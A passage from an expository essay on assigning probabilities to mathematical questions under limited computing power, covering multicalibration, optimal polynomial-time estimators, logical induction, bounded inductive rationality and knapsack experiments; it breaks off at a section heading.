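Their theorem concerns a finite set of problems, from which chance picks one, x, according to some fixed distribution. Let g(x) be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Let F be a collection of tests, each of which assigns a number f(x) between 0 and 1 to every problem, and let ε be a small positive number. Then there is a predictor h, with values between 0 and 1, such that for every test f in F,

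|E[f(x)·(g(x) − h(x))]| ≤ ε,

where E is the average over the distribution of problems. The predictor combines at most about 1/ε² of the tests. If each test takes s steps, computing h takes roughly s/ε² steps, no matter how hard it is to compute g.

MacFie interprets this inequality in terms of a market. A seller charges $h(x) for a ticket that pays $1 if the answer to x is yes, and a trader buys f(x) tickets. The trader gains f(x)·(g(x) − h(x)). With ε = 0.01, no trader whose strategy is in F can gain more than a cent per problem on average, whether they buy or sell tickets.

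Suppose a whole number from 101 to 200 is drawn at random, and a bookmaker sells tickets on each number that pay $1 if it is prime. Twenty-one of the 100 numbers are prime, so the bookmaker might begin by selling every ticket for 21 cents. But a bettor who can tell odd numbers from even ones will buy only the 50 tickets on odd numbers, which cost $10.50 and pay $21. The bettor gains an average of 10.5 cents per number drawn, so the bookmaker raises the price for odd numbers to 42 cents and lowers it to zero for even ones.

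A second bettor, who can also check whether a number is divisible by 3, buys tickets on the 34 numbers divisible by neither 2 nor 3. These tickets cost $14.28 in total and again pay $21. The bookmaker raises the price of each to 21/34 of a dollar, or 62 cents, and lowers the price of all other tickets to zero. A bettor who can check only for divisibility by 2 and 3 can no longer make a profit on average. Every 62-cent price is still wrong, because each ticket is worth either $1 or nothing.

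The general proof also corrects the prices until no bettor in the class can gain more than ε. If someone gains more than that by buying f(x) tickets on each problem, raise each price by ε·f(x). If they gain by selling, lower it by the same amount. Each correction reduces the average squared error, E[(g − h)²], by at least

2ε·ε − ε² = ε².

The average squared error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/ε² corrections. With ε = 0.01 that is 10,000, whether there are a hundred problems or 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If a correction would take a price below 0 or above 1, the bookmaker charges 0 or 1 instead, and Trevisan and colleagues show that the limit still holds. In the example, where the bookmaker moved straight to the correct averages, the squared error fell from 0.166 to 0.122 and then to 0.080.

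The theorem guarantees that good prices exist, but not that anyone can find them. Each step of the proof requires identifying a bettor who is winning. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, 2023) points out that learning h from solved examples may be hard even if g is easy to compute.

The predictor, as bookmaker, also has to do more computing than the tests that bet against it. Trevisan and colleagues prove that for any limit on a predictor's size, there are questions on which a moderately larger test beats every predictor within that limit by a wide margin. *Supersimulators* (2025) partly avoids this restriction by constructing predictors that even polynomially larger tests cannot beat by more than a fixed margin of error, provided the size of the tests may depend on the question.

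### Sorting hard questions into piles

Casacuberta and colleagues start from a stronger theorem, which computer scientists working on fairness proved in 2018 while seeking risk scores that would be accurate for many overlapping groups of people at once. Applied to hard questions, the theorem guarantees a way to sort the questions into about 1/ε piles. Except in very small piles, limited bettors cannot distinguish the true answers from tosses of a coin whose chance of "yes" is the pile's share of yes answers. In the example, one pile has 34 numbers whose answers look to these bettors like tosses of a coin with a 62 percent chance of "prime", and the other has 66 numbers that are certainly not prime.

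A pile with an uneven coin also contains a core on which the coin is fair. The 34 numbers include 21 primes and 13 composites. If we remove any eight of the primes, half of the remaining 26 numbers are prime, and someone who can divide only by 2 and 3 can't beat even odds on them. In general, if the rarer answer makes up a share b of the pile, the core makes up a share 2b. Russell Impagliazzo proved the first theorem of this type in 1995, for questions that every efficient predictor gets wrong some fixed share of the time. So we can think of a moderately hard question as a mixture of cases that a limited reasoner can answer and cases where they can only guess, though they may not be able to tell which are which.

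These results also lead to a measure of information for people with limited computing power. Entropy measures the uncertainty of an outcome in bits, so a fair coin toss has one bit and a certain outcome has none. A mathematical question determines its answer, so the answer has zero entropy given the question. Its pseudoentropy is the entropy of a random answer that limited observers cannot distinguish from the true one. Casacuberta and colleagues describe a theorem for one version of this measure: if no efficient predictor is right with probability above p, the answer has pseudoentropy of at least log₂(1/p) bits. The bound is one bit for a yes-or-no question on which no efficient predictor can beat a coin toss, about 0.42 bits if the best ones are right three times in four, and about 3.3 bits for a digit that none can guess more than one time in ten.

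*Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) extends the link between hardness and entropy to a general family of entropy measures, and a single predictor works for all of them. It also lets the number of possible answers grow like a power of n for problems of length n, while the method of Casacuberta and colleagues allowed only a power of log n.

### What the bettors know about the prices

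In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) ask what it means to give a patient a 70 percent chance of surviving five years, when that patient will either survive or not, and only once. They compare two sets of records. One pairs each patient with what happened, and the other pairs each patient with the toss of a coin that has the predicted bias. The predictions are acceptable if no algorithm in a given class can tell the two sets apart. The real outcomes may be random or completely determined, so the definition also covers mathematical questions.

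It matters how much the people checking the predictions know about them. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits a prediction program.

| What the board can use | Size of a program that passes |
|---|---|
| Patients and outcomes | about s/ε² |
| The prediction for each of these patients as well | about s/ε² |
| Up to q further predictions, for any patients it chooses | s·q^(k/ε²), for some constant k |
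| The code of the program | also much larger than s/ε² |

Here s is the size of the board's tests. With ε = 0.1, the exponent in the third row is 100k. Dwork and colleagues prove that, under plausible assumptions, the size in the last two cases cannot be polynomial in both s and 1/ε. Quoting one price at a time is therefore much safer for a bookmaker than letting bettors ask for any price or read the program that sets the prices.

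### Probabilities for a polynomial-time reasoner

In *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, Kosoy and Appel (2016) treat predictors of this type as the probabilities of someone with limited computing power. In their opening example, a car passes with the licence plate 7614829, and a friend claims that the number is composite and offers odds of 10 to 1. About one number in 16 of this size is prime. This one is odd, which doubles the chance, and it is not divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance by a further 3/2 and 5/4, to about 24 percent (Kosoy and Appel round an earlier step and get 22). A $1 bet that the number is prime therefore has an expected gain of about $1.60. It is a good bet, even though it loses because 7614829 is 271 × 28099.

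In their general theory, k measures the size of the problems, and there is a distribution of problems for each k. An estimator P is optimal if it runs in polynomial time and, for every other polynomial-time estimator Q,

E[(P − g)²] ≤ E[(Q − g)²] + δ(k),

where δ(k) is negligible or shrinks in some other specified way. Squared error is a suitable measure because a person who thinks that yes has a chance of y gets the lowest expected error by announcing y. Kosoy and Appel prove that optimality is nearly equivalent to a betting condition, under which no polynomial-time bettor who sees P's prices can profit from them by more than a similarly small amount. This is approximation in a different sense from filling a knapsack nearly as well as possible, because the error is in the forecast and not in the value of a solution.

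Suppose a one-to-one one-way function f exists. Someone picks two random bit strings, x and y, publishes f(x) and y, and asks whether x and y both have a 1 in an odd number of positions. Because f is one-to-one, the published values determine the answer, but no polynomial-time estimator does noticeably better than always announcing a probability of 1/2.

Optimal estimators obey several laws of probability approximately, under technical conditions on the errors and on the help that the algorithms receive.

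- They are calibrated. Among the problems to which P gives a probability between a and b, the share of yes answers also lies between a and b, give or take √(ε/α), where α is the chance of drawing such a problem and ε is a small error term. With ε = 0.0001, the margin is 2 percentage points if α is a quarter, and 10 points if it is one in a hundred.
- They are additive. If no problem has both of two properties, the sum of the estimators for the two is an optimal estimator for "one or the other".
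- They can be conditioned. Dividing the estimator for "A and B" by the one for B gives an optimal estimator for A on the problems that have property B, unless these are too rare.
- They can be multiplied. If knowing whether a problem has property B is no help to a polynomial-time algorithm that is estimating A, the product of the estimators is optimal for "A and B". Kosoy and Appel prove this for one precise version of independence.

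Certainty works differently. An estimate of 1 does not guarantee that the answer is yes, because the theory controls only average errors.

Conditioning can make sense even when the condition is false. Lipman complained that including impossible worlds among the states forces people to have preferences given contradictory information. In Kosoy and Appel's theory, if it is hard enough to find out that a problem lacks property B, the probability of A given B is still well defined for that problem, up to a small average error. So a limited reasoner can meaningfully ask "what if this number were prime?" about a composite number if it is hard enough to find out that the number is composite.

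Whether an optimal estimator exists depends on the help available. If a short piece of advice is prepared in advance for each problem size, with no limit on the effort spent preparing it, then an optimal estimator exists for every problem, under a looser standard for the size of the error. The advice is the best short program for problems of that size, and that program may be impossible to compute.

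The estimator needs no advice if it can efficiently generate random problems along with their answers, as a teacher does when writing an exam from the answer key. It tries every short program on these practice problems for a limited time, then applies the one with the lowest squared error to the real problem. Where optimal estimators exist, any two of them differ very little on average.

### One number, one digit, one knapsack

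All these guarantees hold only on average over a distribution of problems, and only against a particular class of rivals. The prices for the numbers from 101 to 200 show how much the guarantees depend on that class. Among these numbers, 187 is composite (11 × 17) and 199 is prime.

| Bettors can check divisibility by | Numbers not ruled out | Ticket on "187 is prime" | Ticket on "199 is prime" |
|---|---|---|---|
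| nothing | 100 | 21¢ | 21¢ |
| 2 | 50 | 42¢ | 42¢ |
| 2, 3 | 34 | 62¢ | 62¢ |
| 2, 3, 5 | 28 | 75¢ | 75¢ |
| 2, 3, 5, 7 | 25 | 84¢ | 84¢ |
| 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 | 22 | 0¢ | 95¢ |
| 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 | 21 | 0¢ | $1 |

Each price is right given what the bettors in its row can do. As the bettors learn to do more, the average squared error over all the numbers falls with every row, but the price of the ticket on 187 moves away from the ticket's true value four times before reaching it.

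If 187 were the only number we could be asked about, the best price would be zero for everyone, because a program that prints "not prime" takes no time. MacFie concludes that we can speak of a best probability only for a family of questions, and that the choice of family is partly subjective. A number on a licence plate could count as a random seven-digit number or as a random odd one. If the friend tends to pick numbers that look prime but are not, the number belongs to a third family, with a different probability.

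A worst-case guarantee would not depend on a distribution, but it would be useless. MacFie notes that by this standard, always answering 1/2 is the best policy for anyone who can't solve the problem exactly. Traders who can choose the problems are also much harder to guard against. For satisfiability problems such as 3-SAT, MacFie cites a theorem that, unless P = NP, polynomial-time traders can beat any polynomial-time pricing rule by some fixed amount for infinitely many problem sizes.

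The theory can even give the answer that Savage wanted to avoid in the digit bet. Suppose the only question for each k is whether the k-th digit of √2 is 7. An algorithm can compute the digit in time polynomial in k, so an optimal estimator must be right up to a small error, and the box is again worth either $0 or $200. More generally, Kosoy and Appel prove that when the answer depends only on k, an estimator without advice can be optimal only if it is almost perfect, because a competing estimator could store the answer in a single bit. If no efficient algorithm is that accurate, there is no optimal estimator.

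A probability of one in ten requires a different family of questions. For example, we could draw a position at random from the first 2ⁿ digits of √2 and allow only polynomially many steps in n to find the digit there. Nobody knows a method that fast, so one in ten is plausible. But mathematicians have not even proved that the ten digits are equally common in √2.

To price the security on item 8 in the knapsack, a person could make up thousands of ten-item problems, solve them by computer and count how often an item with a similar rank and weight belongs to the best set. This would replace the vague range from 0.2 to 0.6 with a single number, but that number would depend on how the person made up the problems. It would also be the price of a type of item in a type of problem, with no guarantee about items 2, 5 and 8.

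### What this adds to Savage

Savage sets no outside standard for a person's probabilities. If we allow Hacking's worlds, one person can price the ticket on 187 at 5 cents and another at 95 cents, and both can be rational. The predictor theorem provides a standard for rules that set prices. Once we fix the distribution and the class of bettors, whether a rule loses money to those bettors doesn't depend on what the person using it believes. Savage's freedom to choose a prior remains only in the choice of distribution.

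The theory also suggests what a probability about mathematics refers to. The states can be the other problems the person might have faced, such as the other 33 numbers between 101 and 200 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 3. None of these states is contradictory. Kosoy and Appel motivate their definition by describing someone who learns only certain features of a problem and averages over all the problems that share them. This averaging is ordinary conditional probability.

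But a person who has read the number 187 knows more than these features. By Bayes' law they should use everything they know, which brings the probability back to zero. Good's Stooge avoided this by hiding what he was measuring. Here the person ignores information that they have but can't use, which Savage's axioms do not permit. The justification comes instead from the theorems showing that limited rivals can't do noticeably better on average with the same information.

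That justification covers only questions that belong to a family and that somebody can eventually settle. Kosoy and Appel are reluctant to assign a probability to the statement that there are no odd perfect numbers (numbers equal to the sum of their smaller divisors), because nobody knows how long a bet on it would take to resolve. Logical induction, a theory from the same year, does assign probabilities to such statements.

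## Beliefs that become coherent as computing time grows

Under logical induction, the statement that there are no odd perfect numbers has a price every day, even if nobody ever proves or disproves it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) develops the theory by relaxing de Finetti's betting test. In de Finetti's test, a person fails if a gambler who may know any mathematical fact can inflict one sure loss. In the relaxed test, the gambler is a program with limited time, and the person fails only if the program can win without limit while risking a limited amount. Someone who passes may be incoherent on any given day, as long as their probabilities become coherent in the long run.

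### A market in mathematical statements

The theory describes a person who assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities once a day. The language might be that of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The probability of a sentence φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is also the price in dollars of a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. A slow deductive process outputs theorems. By day n, it might have output every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

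A trader is a program that each day produces an order to buy and sell shares. On day n it may use a number of steps polynomial in n, so it can compute more on later days. The order can depend on past and current prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price never causes a jump in the order.

Some sentences can never be proved or refuted, so shares in them never pay out. The theory therefore values a trader's holdings in every world that the published theorems don't rule out. A world here assigns true or false to each sentence, and it only has to agree with those theorems and the meanings of words like "and" and "not". Most of these worlds contradict arithmetic, as Hacking's worlds may.

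A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all the worlds still open on each day, has a lower limit but no upper limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is published on day 10, the trader's net worth never falls below −$4.50, and from then on it grows by 50 cents a day. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. If φ costs 20 cents, ψ costs 30 cents and "φ or ψ" is a published theorem, then a share of φ and a share of ψ together cost 50 cents and are worth at least $1 in every open world.

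A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can produce one for any deductive process.

### Finding the day's prices

The algorithm works through a list that contains every polynomial-time trader, taking one more into account each day. It gives each trader copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down a copy's orders if they could lose more than its budget in some open world. It then adds the orders together, giving the copy of the k-th trader with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2^(−k−b), so the combined trader can never lose more than $2.

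The combined order depends on the day's prices, which the algorithm still has to choose. It searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. For example, suppose there is one sentence and two traders. At a price of p dollars, the first trader orders 2 × (0.8 − p) shares and the second orders 0.2 − p shares, where a negative number means selling.

| Price | First trader | Second trader | Combined order |
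|---|---|---|---|
| 20¢ | buys 1.2 | does nothing | buys 1.2 |
| 60¢ | buys 0.4 | sells 0.4 | none |
| 80¢ | does nothing | sells 0.6 | sells 0.6 |

The algorithm sets the price at 60 cents. If the sentence turns out to be true, the first trader gains 16 cents and the second loses 16. A trader that keeps losing uses up its budget and stops affecting prices.

With many sentences, the order for one can depend on the prices of the others. Suitable prices still exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that any continuous map from a cube to itself leaves some point in place. At these prices, the combined trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't gain in any world. The algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. Its total gains therefore stay below $1. If any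 trader could exploit the market, the combined trader would also gain without limit, so no trader can.

The proof needs each trader's order to be continuous in the price because some sentences refer to their own price. One such sentence amounts to "my price today is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy it at every price below 50 cents and sell it at every other price, the trader's order would never be zero. A continuous order that changes from buying to selling must be zero at some price in between. When there is one such sentence for each day, their prices in a logical inductor approach 50 cents.

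### What the prices do in the long run

Garrabrant and colleagues prove most of their theorems by describing a trader that would exploit any market in which the theorem failed. The price of every sentence, for example, approaches a limit,

P∞(φ) = lim Pₙ(φ).

If a share's price fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could make unlimited profit by repeatedly buying below 40 cents and selling above 60, without ever holding more than one share.

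The limits are coherent. P∞(φ) is 1 if φ is a theorem and 0 if its negation is, and if φ and ψ provably can't both be true, then

P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ).

If the left side were 5 cents higher than the right, a trader could eventually make nearly 5 cents every day by selling one share of "φ or ψ" and buying one share each of φ and ψ.

If a sentence can be neither proved nor refuted, the limit of its price lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the limit were 0, a trader could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on. It would spend no more than $1 in total but accumulate an unlimited number of shares, each worth $1 in some open world.

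If there is an odd perfect number, the price of "there are no odd perfect numbers" goes to $0, because checking that number refutes the statement. If there is none, the price goes to $1 when the axioms imply this. When the axioms do not settle the matter, the price stays below $1 however many numbers people check. The same would hold for the statement about zeros among the digits of π, whose probability Gödel expected to approach 1. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can be coherent in the limit and also approach certainty about every general statement as its instances are confirmed.

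Coherence in the limit is not a demanding requirement on its own. An algorithm that Abram Demski published in 2012 already achieved it, and a person could meet it while holding absurd beliefs about each statement until the day someone proves it. The more useful theorems concern beliefs formed before there is a proof. Suppose a program can write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … in polynomial time, although the proofs may take far longer to find. Then

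Pₙ(φₙ) → 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could learn to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones. Their other example is a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. As n grows, the price on day n of "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" approaches $1, even though nobody could run the program on that input until long after day n. The total price of the three separate outputs also approaches $1 before anyone knows which one is correct.

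### A sequence of remote digits

Let φₙ be the sentence "the 10ⁿ-th digit of √2 is 7". Writing it down takes very little time, but no known method finds the digit in time polynomial in n. Suppose that whatever rule a trader uses to pick out infinitely many of these sentences, a tenth of the ones it picks are true. This is a version of pseudorandomness in which the traders play the part of the efficient tests. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day n then approaches the right frequency:

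Pₙ(φₙ) → 1/10.

If the price were below 9 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy a share at that price, wait until the digit was known, and then buy the next share priced below 9 cents. The trader would gain at least a cent per share on average and never hold more than one unsettled share. Once the deductive process reaches a digit, the price of the sentence about it moves to zero or $1.

If φₙ were instead about the n-th digit, the price on day n would have to approach $0 or $1, for the same reason as with Kosoy and Appel's optimal estimators.

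The digit bet concerns the 10,000th digit, so it is about φ₄, the fourth sentence in the sequence. The theorem applies to prices far along the sequence and does not constrain the price of φ₄ on day 4, so it does not imply that the box is worth $180 before someone computes the digit.

### Prices and Savage's probabilities

Unlike Savage's theory, logical induction has no acts and no utility function. Its prices come from an algorithm and its traders' gains are in dollars, so it is closer to de Finetti's betting rates than to Savage's axioms.

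The theory also allows incoherence on any particular day. A logical inductor whose prices are all set to zero on day 23 is still a logical inductor, because traders can gain only a limited amount from one day's wrong prices. Seidenfeld and colleagues' rate of incoherence would measure the error on that day.

Savage's person learns by Bayes' law, while these prices change because the deductive process publishes new theorems, traders' fortunes change and new traders join. Some features of Bayesian learning still reappear in the long run. Dividing the price of "φ and ψ" by the price of ψ gives a conditional price for φ, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these conditional prices form a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added as an axiom. Early on, the ratio can far exceed 100 percent, so the definition caps the conditional price at 100 percent. For example, if "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents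 on day 17 and ψ costs 1 cent, the ratio is 1,200 percent.

A Bayesian's probability today is the average of the probabilities they might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Prices in a logical inductor eventually satisfy a similar condition. If a program can write down the sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … in polynomial time, the gap between the price of φₙ on day n and the market's expected price for it on a chosen later day shrinks to zero as n grows. Someone with such beliefs does not expect further thought to shift their probabilities in a particular direction.

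### Running time, dates and decisions

Garrabrant and colleagues accept that their algorithm can't be used in practice. It searches for prices by brute force. To keep traders within their budgets, it must also work out which combinations of truth values the published theorems allow, which is a satisfiability problem like 3-SAT. They compare the algorithm with Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of prediction, which describes an ideal way to learn from observations, though no computer can carry it out. They note that a stricter limit on traders, such as n² steps on day n, would give a faster algorithm with weaker guarantees.

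The lack of deadlines is a more serious problem. By the inequalities in the proof, the 100th trader on the list, starting with a budget of $1, can gain up to about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars before the combined trader's limit stops it. A pattern that only this trader exploits could therefore stay mispriced for a very long time. No logical inductor can have a general timetable either. Suppose a program could calculate, for every theorem and every level below 100 percent, a date after which the theorem's price would stay above that level. The price of an unprovable sentence settles below some such level, so it would eventually be below that level after the calculated date. A program could then determine whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking for such a failure, which no program can do in general.

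This second argument applies to any method that assigns a price to every sentence and never becomes certain of an unprovable one. It does not rule out deadlines for a narrower class of questions. But the theorems offer very little help to someone who has to choose today, because they are compatible with any prices for the first million days.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, add that the logical induction algorithm does not make decisions, even about what to think about. It therefore does not answer Savage's question about the effort of thinking.

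### Testing advice instead of pricing sentences

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar long-run test directly to choices. They argue that Bayesian decision theory, which includes Savage's, gives no advice to reasoners with limited computing power. Suppose someone must choose between 60 cents and a bet that pays $1 if the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of π is 1 and nothing if it is 0. As in Savage's own example, the theory implies only that they should compute the digit, which nobody can do here. Oesterheld and colleagues think it is clearly rational to take the 60 cents if nobody can predict the digit better than a coin toss. Hacking's version of the theory permits either choice.

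Their other argument is that logical omniscience can lead to a contradiction. Suppose a program has to choose between option A, which pays 50 cents, and option B, which pays $1 if the program chooses A on this problem and nothing if it chooses B. A logically omniscient program knows which option it will choose, so it also knows that the other one pays more. Therefore no program can be logically omniscient and always choose the option it knows is better.

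Using a logical inductor's prices as probabilities and maximizing expected utility fails, according to Oesterheld and colleagues, because it requires claims about what would have happened if the program had chosen differently. Garrabrant had pointed this out earlier. A bet on "if I choose B, I will get $1" is settled only when the program chooses B. If it almost never does, traders have little to gain by correcting a wrong price. Choosing at random now and then would fix this, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require people to randomize.

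In their theory, an agent faces a series of decision problems. In round t it picks one of a finite number of options, states an estimate eₜ of the reward it will get, and then receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The rewards of the options it did not pick play no part in the theory. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a certain reward. The agent has to pass a test with two parts:

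- **No overestimation.** The average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T rounds must approach zero or stay below it as T grows.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation in some rounds. Over these tests, the running total of reward minus promise must fall without limit.

An agent may therefore ignore a hypothesis that predicts a higher reward only if the agent keeps testing it and the predictions keep turning out too high. Comparing average rewards would not be enough. Suppose the options are numbers and the reward is the number chosen. "Take the largest" is the best rule, but it will look worse than a poor rule if the agent tests it mainly in rounds where all the numbers are small.

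### A digit or a sure payment

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the test with a series of bets on π. In round t, the agent can take the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π as its reward or accept a sure payment. Suppose the sure payment alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 and the agent can't predict the digits better than a coin toss.

One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. Because the promise is always accurate, the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least the sure payment, which is 0.4 in one kind of round and 0.6 in the other. A second hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. The digit pays 0.5 on average, so this hypothesis gains about 0.01 per test, its running total rises, and the agent can't keep rejecting it either. The same holds for promises of 0.499, 0.4999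 and so on, so in the long run the estimate must be at least 0.5 when the sure payment is 0.4.

The agent's estimates now average at least (0.5 + 0.6)/2 = 0.55. Since it is not allowed to overestimate, it must earn at least 0.55 on average. Always taking the sure payment or always taking the digit earns only 0.5. The agent can reach 0.55 only by taking the digit in nearly all the rounds where the sure payment is 0.4, and the sure payment in nearly all the others.

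The test also handles the contradictory offer. Suppose a hypothesis recommends A and promises a reward of 0.5. Choosing A always yields at least that much, so the agent must average at least 0.5 to pass. Option B yields nothing whenever the agent chooses it, so the agent must choose A in nearly every round.

### Passing the test

An agent can pass the test by holding an auction in each round. Every hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises or its balance, whichever is lower. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid and receives the reward. The agent uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, such as 1/(t·i²) in round t for the i-th hypothesis on the list. The allowances let a hypothesis that has run out of money bid again from time to time.

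With these allowances, the agent's estimates exceed its rewards by a total of at most about 24 in the first million rounds, or less than 0.00003 per round. But an agent with very low estimates can easily meet this condition, and the coverage condition has no such deadline. Suppose the hypothesis that recommends the sure payment is first on the list and the second hypothesis about π is 1,000th. The second hypothesis about π can't win a round until it can bid more than 0.4, and saving that much from its allowance would take a number of rounds more than 170,000 digits long. Larger allowances of 1/(√t·i²), which the theory also permits, would reduce this to about 40 billion rounds, but would raise the limit on overestimation in the first million rounds to about 0.003 per round.

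The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests. Otherwise a hypothesis could predict the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it. Bookmakers who face bettors with limited computing time have the same problem.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the hypotheses include all efficiently computable ones, an agent that passes does at least as well in the long run as any option with a guaranteed reward that an efficient program can identify. It also earns at least the average reward of an option whose rewards are truly random, or pseudorandom given the agent's computing power.

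A common alternative standard is to minimize regret, the difference between the best available reward and the reward received. Oesterheld and colleagues object that minimizing regret can lead to less reward. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between two options and takes the first with probability p. The first option gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2, and the second gives p/4 more. An agent that always takes the first option receives 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4. One that always takes the second has no regret but receives only 1/4.

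When two such agents play a game repeatedly, they can settle into almost any pattern that gives each more than it could guarantee for itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray, the agents can learn to cooperate even though each cares only about the current round. The theory doesn't imply that they will cooperate, so it has limited use for predicting how a game will go.

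Unlike Savage's chooser, the agent doesn't have to rank all acts, because it only makes one choice and one estimate in each round. The theory takes the rewards as given instead of deriving utilities from preferences. It also doesn't determine how to take a one-time bet on a digit, and Oesterheld and colleagues argue that people could not in practice use any theory to work out what odds to accept on a particular open conjecture. The test doesn't require the agent's estimates to be coherent with one another, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version could guarantee the kind of coherence that logical inductors achieve.

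## How people choose when the best option is hard to find

Most experiments on computational uncertainty use the knapsack problem, because the experimenter can compute the best answer and the subjects usually can't. We learn a lot from these experiments about how well people search and how hard they try, but less about Savage's axioms, because few experimenters ask subjects to bet on what the best answer is.

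### Four minutes with a knapsack

In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 young adults eight knapsack problems with 10 to 12 items each. The subjects clicked items in and out of the knapsack on a screen that showed the total value and weight. They had two attempts at each problem, each lasting up to four minutes, and could submit a set whenever they liked. Each attempt earned up to $4, in proportion to the value of the submitted set.

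The subjects found the best set in 37 percent of attempts. They tried about 14 different sets, and someone who drew that many full sets at random would have succeeded about 10 percent of the time. The success rate ranged from 3 percent on the hardest problem to 74 percent on the easiest. But the average submission was worth 97.4 percent of the maximum, compared with 85.3 percent for a random full set. At $4 per attempt, the shortfall cost subjects about ten cents each time.

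Subjects who found the best set often didn't seem to know they had. Of those who found it on their first attempt at a problem, 31 percent submitted a different set on their second. Some may have been sure of their answer and then forgotten the items, but more likely they had never been sure.

### What makes a problem hard for people

The best predictor of success was a measure called Sahni-k, which comes from an algorithm by the computer scientist Sartaj Sahni. The algorithm starts with a group of k items, then adds the others in order of value per unit of weight, skipping any that don't fit. It does this for every group of k items and keeps the best result. The Sahni-k of a problem is the smallest k for which this method finds the best set. The ten-item knapsack from earlier sections shows how this works.

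| k | Possible starting groups | Best set found | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 322 |
| 1 | 10 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 367 |
| 2 | 45 | 1, 3, 4, 6, 8 | 372 |
| 3 | 120 | 2, 5, 8 | 375 |

So this problem has a Sahni-k of 3. Since the best set has only three items, the greedy rule of picking items by value per unit of weight doesn't help, and the method amounts to trying every group of three.

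Bossaerts and colleagues report that about 77 percent of the subjects found the best set when the Sahni-k was 0, but only about 7 percent did when it was 4. Subjects also worked harder on problems with a higher Sahni-k, which is puzzling because nobody can calculate a problem's Sahni-k without already knowing the best set.

A likely explanation is that people notice the difficulty only while they are searching. Bossaerts (2026), in *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty*, reviews two decades of this research and concludes that people don't appear to decide in advance how much effort to spend on a hard choice. Brain signals early in a task are also unrelated to measures of how hard the problem is. For example, someone may stop searching if their first set of items fills the knapsack, but keep swapping items if it leaves a gap. These findings are evidence against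 models in which people weigh the benefit of thinking against the effort before they begin, but not against models in which they reconsider after each step.

With only eight problems, Murawski and Bossaerts couldn't fully separate the effect of Sahni-k from the effects of other features. People also succeeded less often when there were more items, more possible sets, or a higher correlation between values and weights, which makes it harder to see which items have the most value for their weight. Sahni-k also assumes one particular algorithm, which people might not be using.

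Franco (2021), in *Computational complexity of decisions*, developed measures of difficulty that do not depend on any algorithm. One of them, typical-case complexity, applies to yes-or-no versions of a problem. For the knapsack, the question is whether any set of items within the weight limit reaches a given target value. According to *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity* (2024), the difficulty depends on the target as a share of the items' total value. The answer is typically yes when the share is low and no when it is high, and the hard questions lie in a narrow range in between.

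The items in the ten-item knapsack are worth 836 in total. The greedy set exceeds a target of 250 (30 percent of the total), and a quick calculation that allows one item to be cut rules out a target of 500 (60 percent). Only a search can settle whether a target of 370 (44 percent) can be reached. Unlike Sahni-k, the target's share of the total value is known before anyone has solved the problem.

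Franco tested such measures on the knapsack problem, the traveling salesman problem and 3-SAT. The measures predicted both accuracy and time spent in a similar way for all three problems. In the 2024 experiment, people answered 78 percent of yes-or-no knapsack questions correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Several studies have found the link between Sahni-k and success. An earlier experiment with 124 people found it on the same eight problems, and a later one found it among 78 people who were also trading in a market. *Not so smart?* (2023) found it again in a drug experiment in which people solved 50.3 percent of the problems. "Smart" drugs made them try harder, but the quality of their effort fell, so effort alone does not reliably predict performance. Bossaerts or Murawski took part in most of these studies, but *Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation*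 provides some independent support. In that study, animals chose combinations of items for juice and took longer when the best combination required a more complex algorithm.

### How people search

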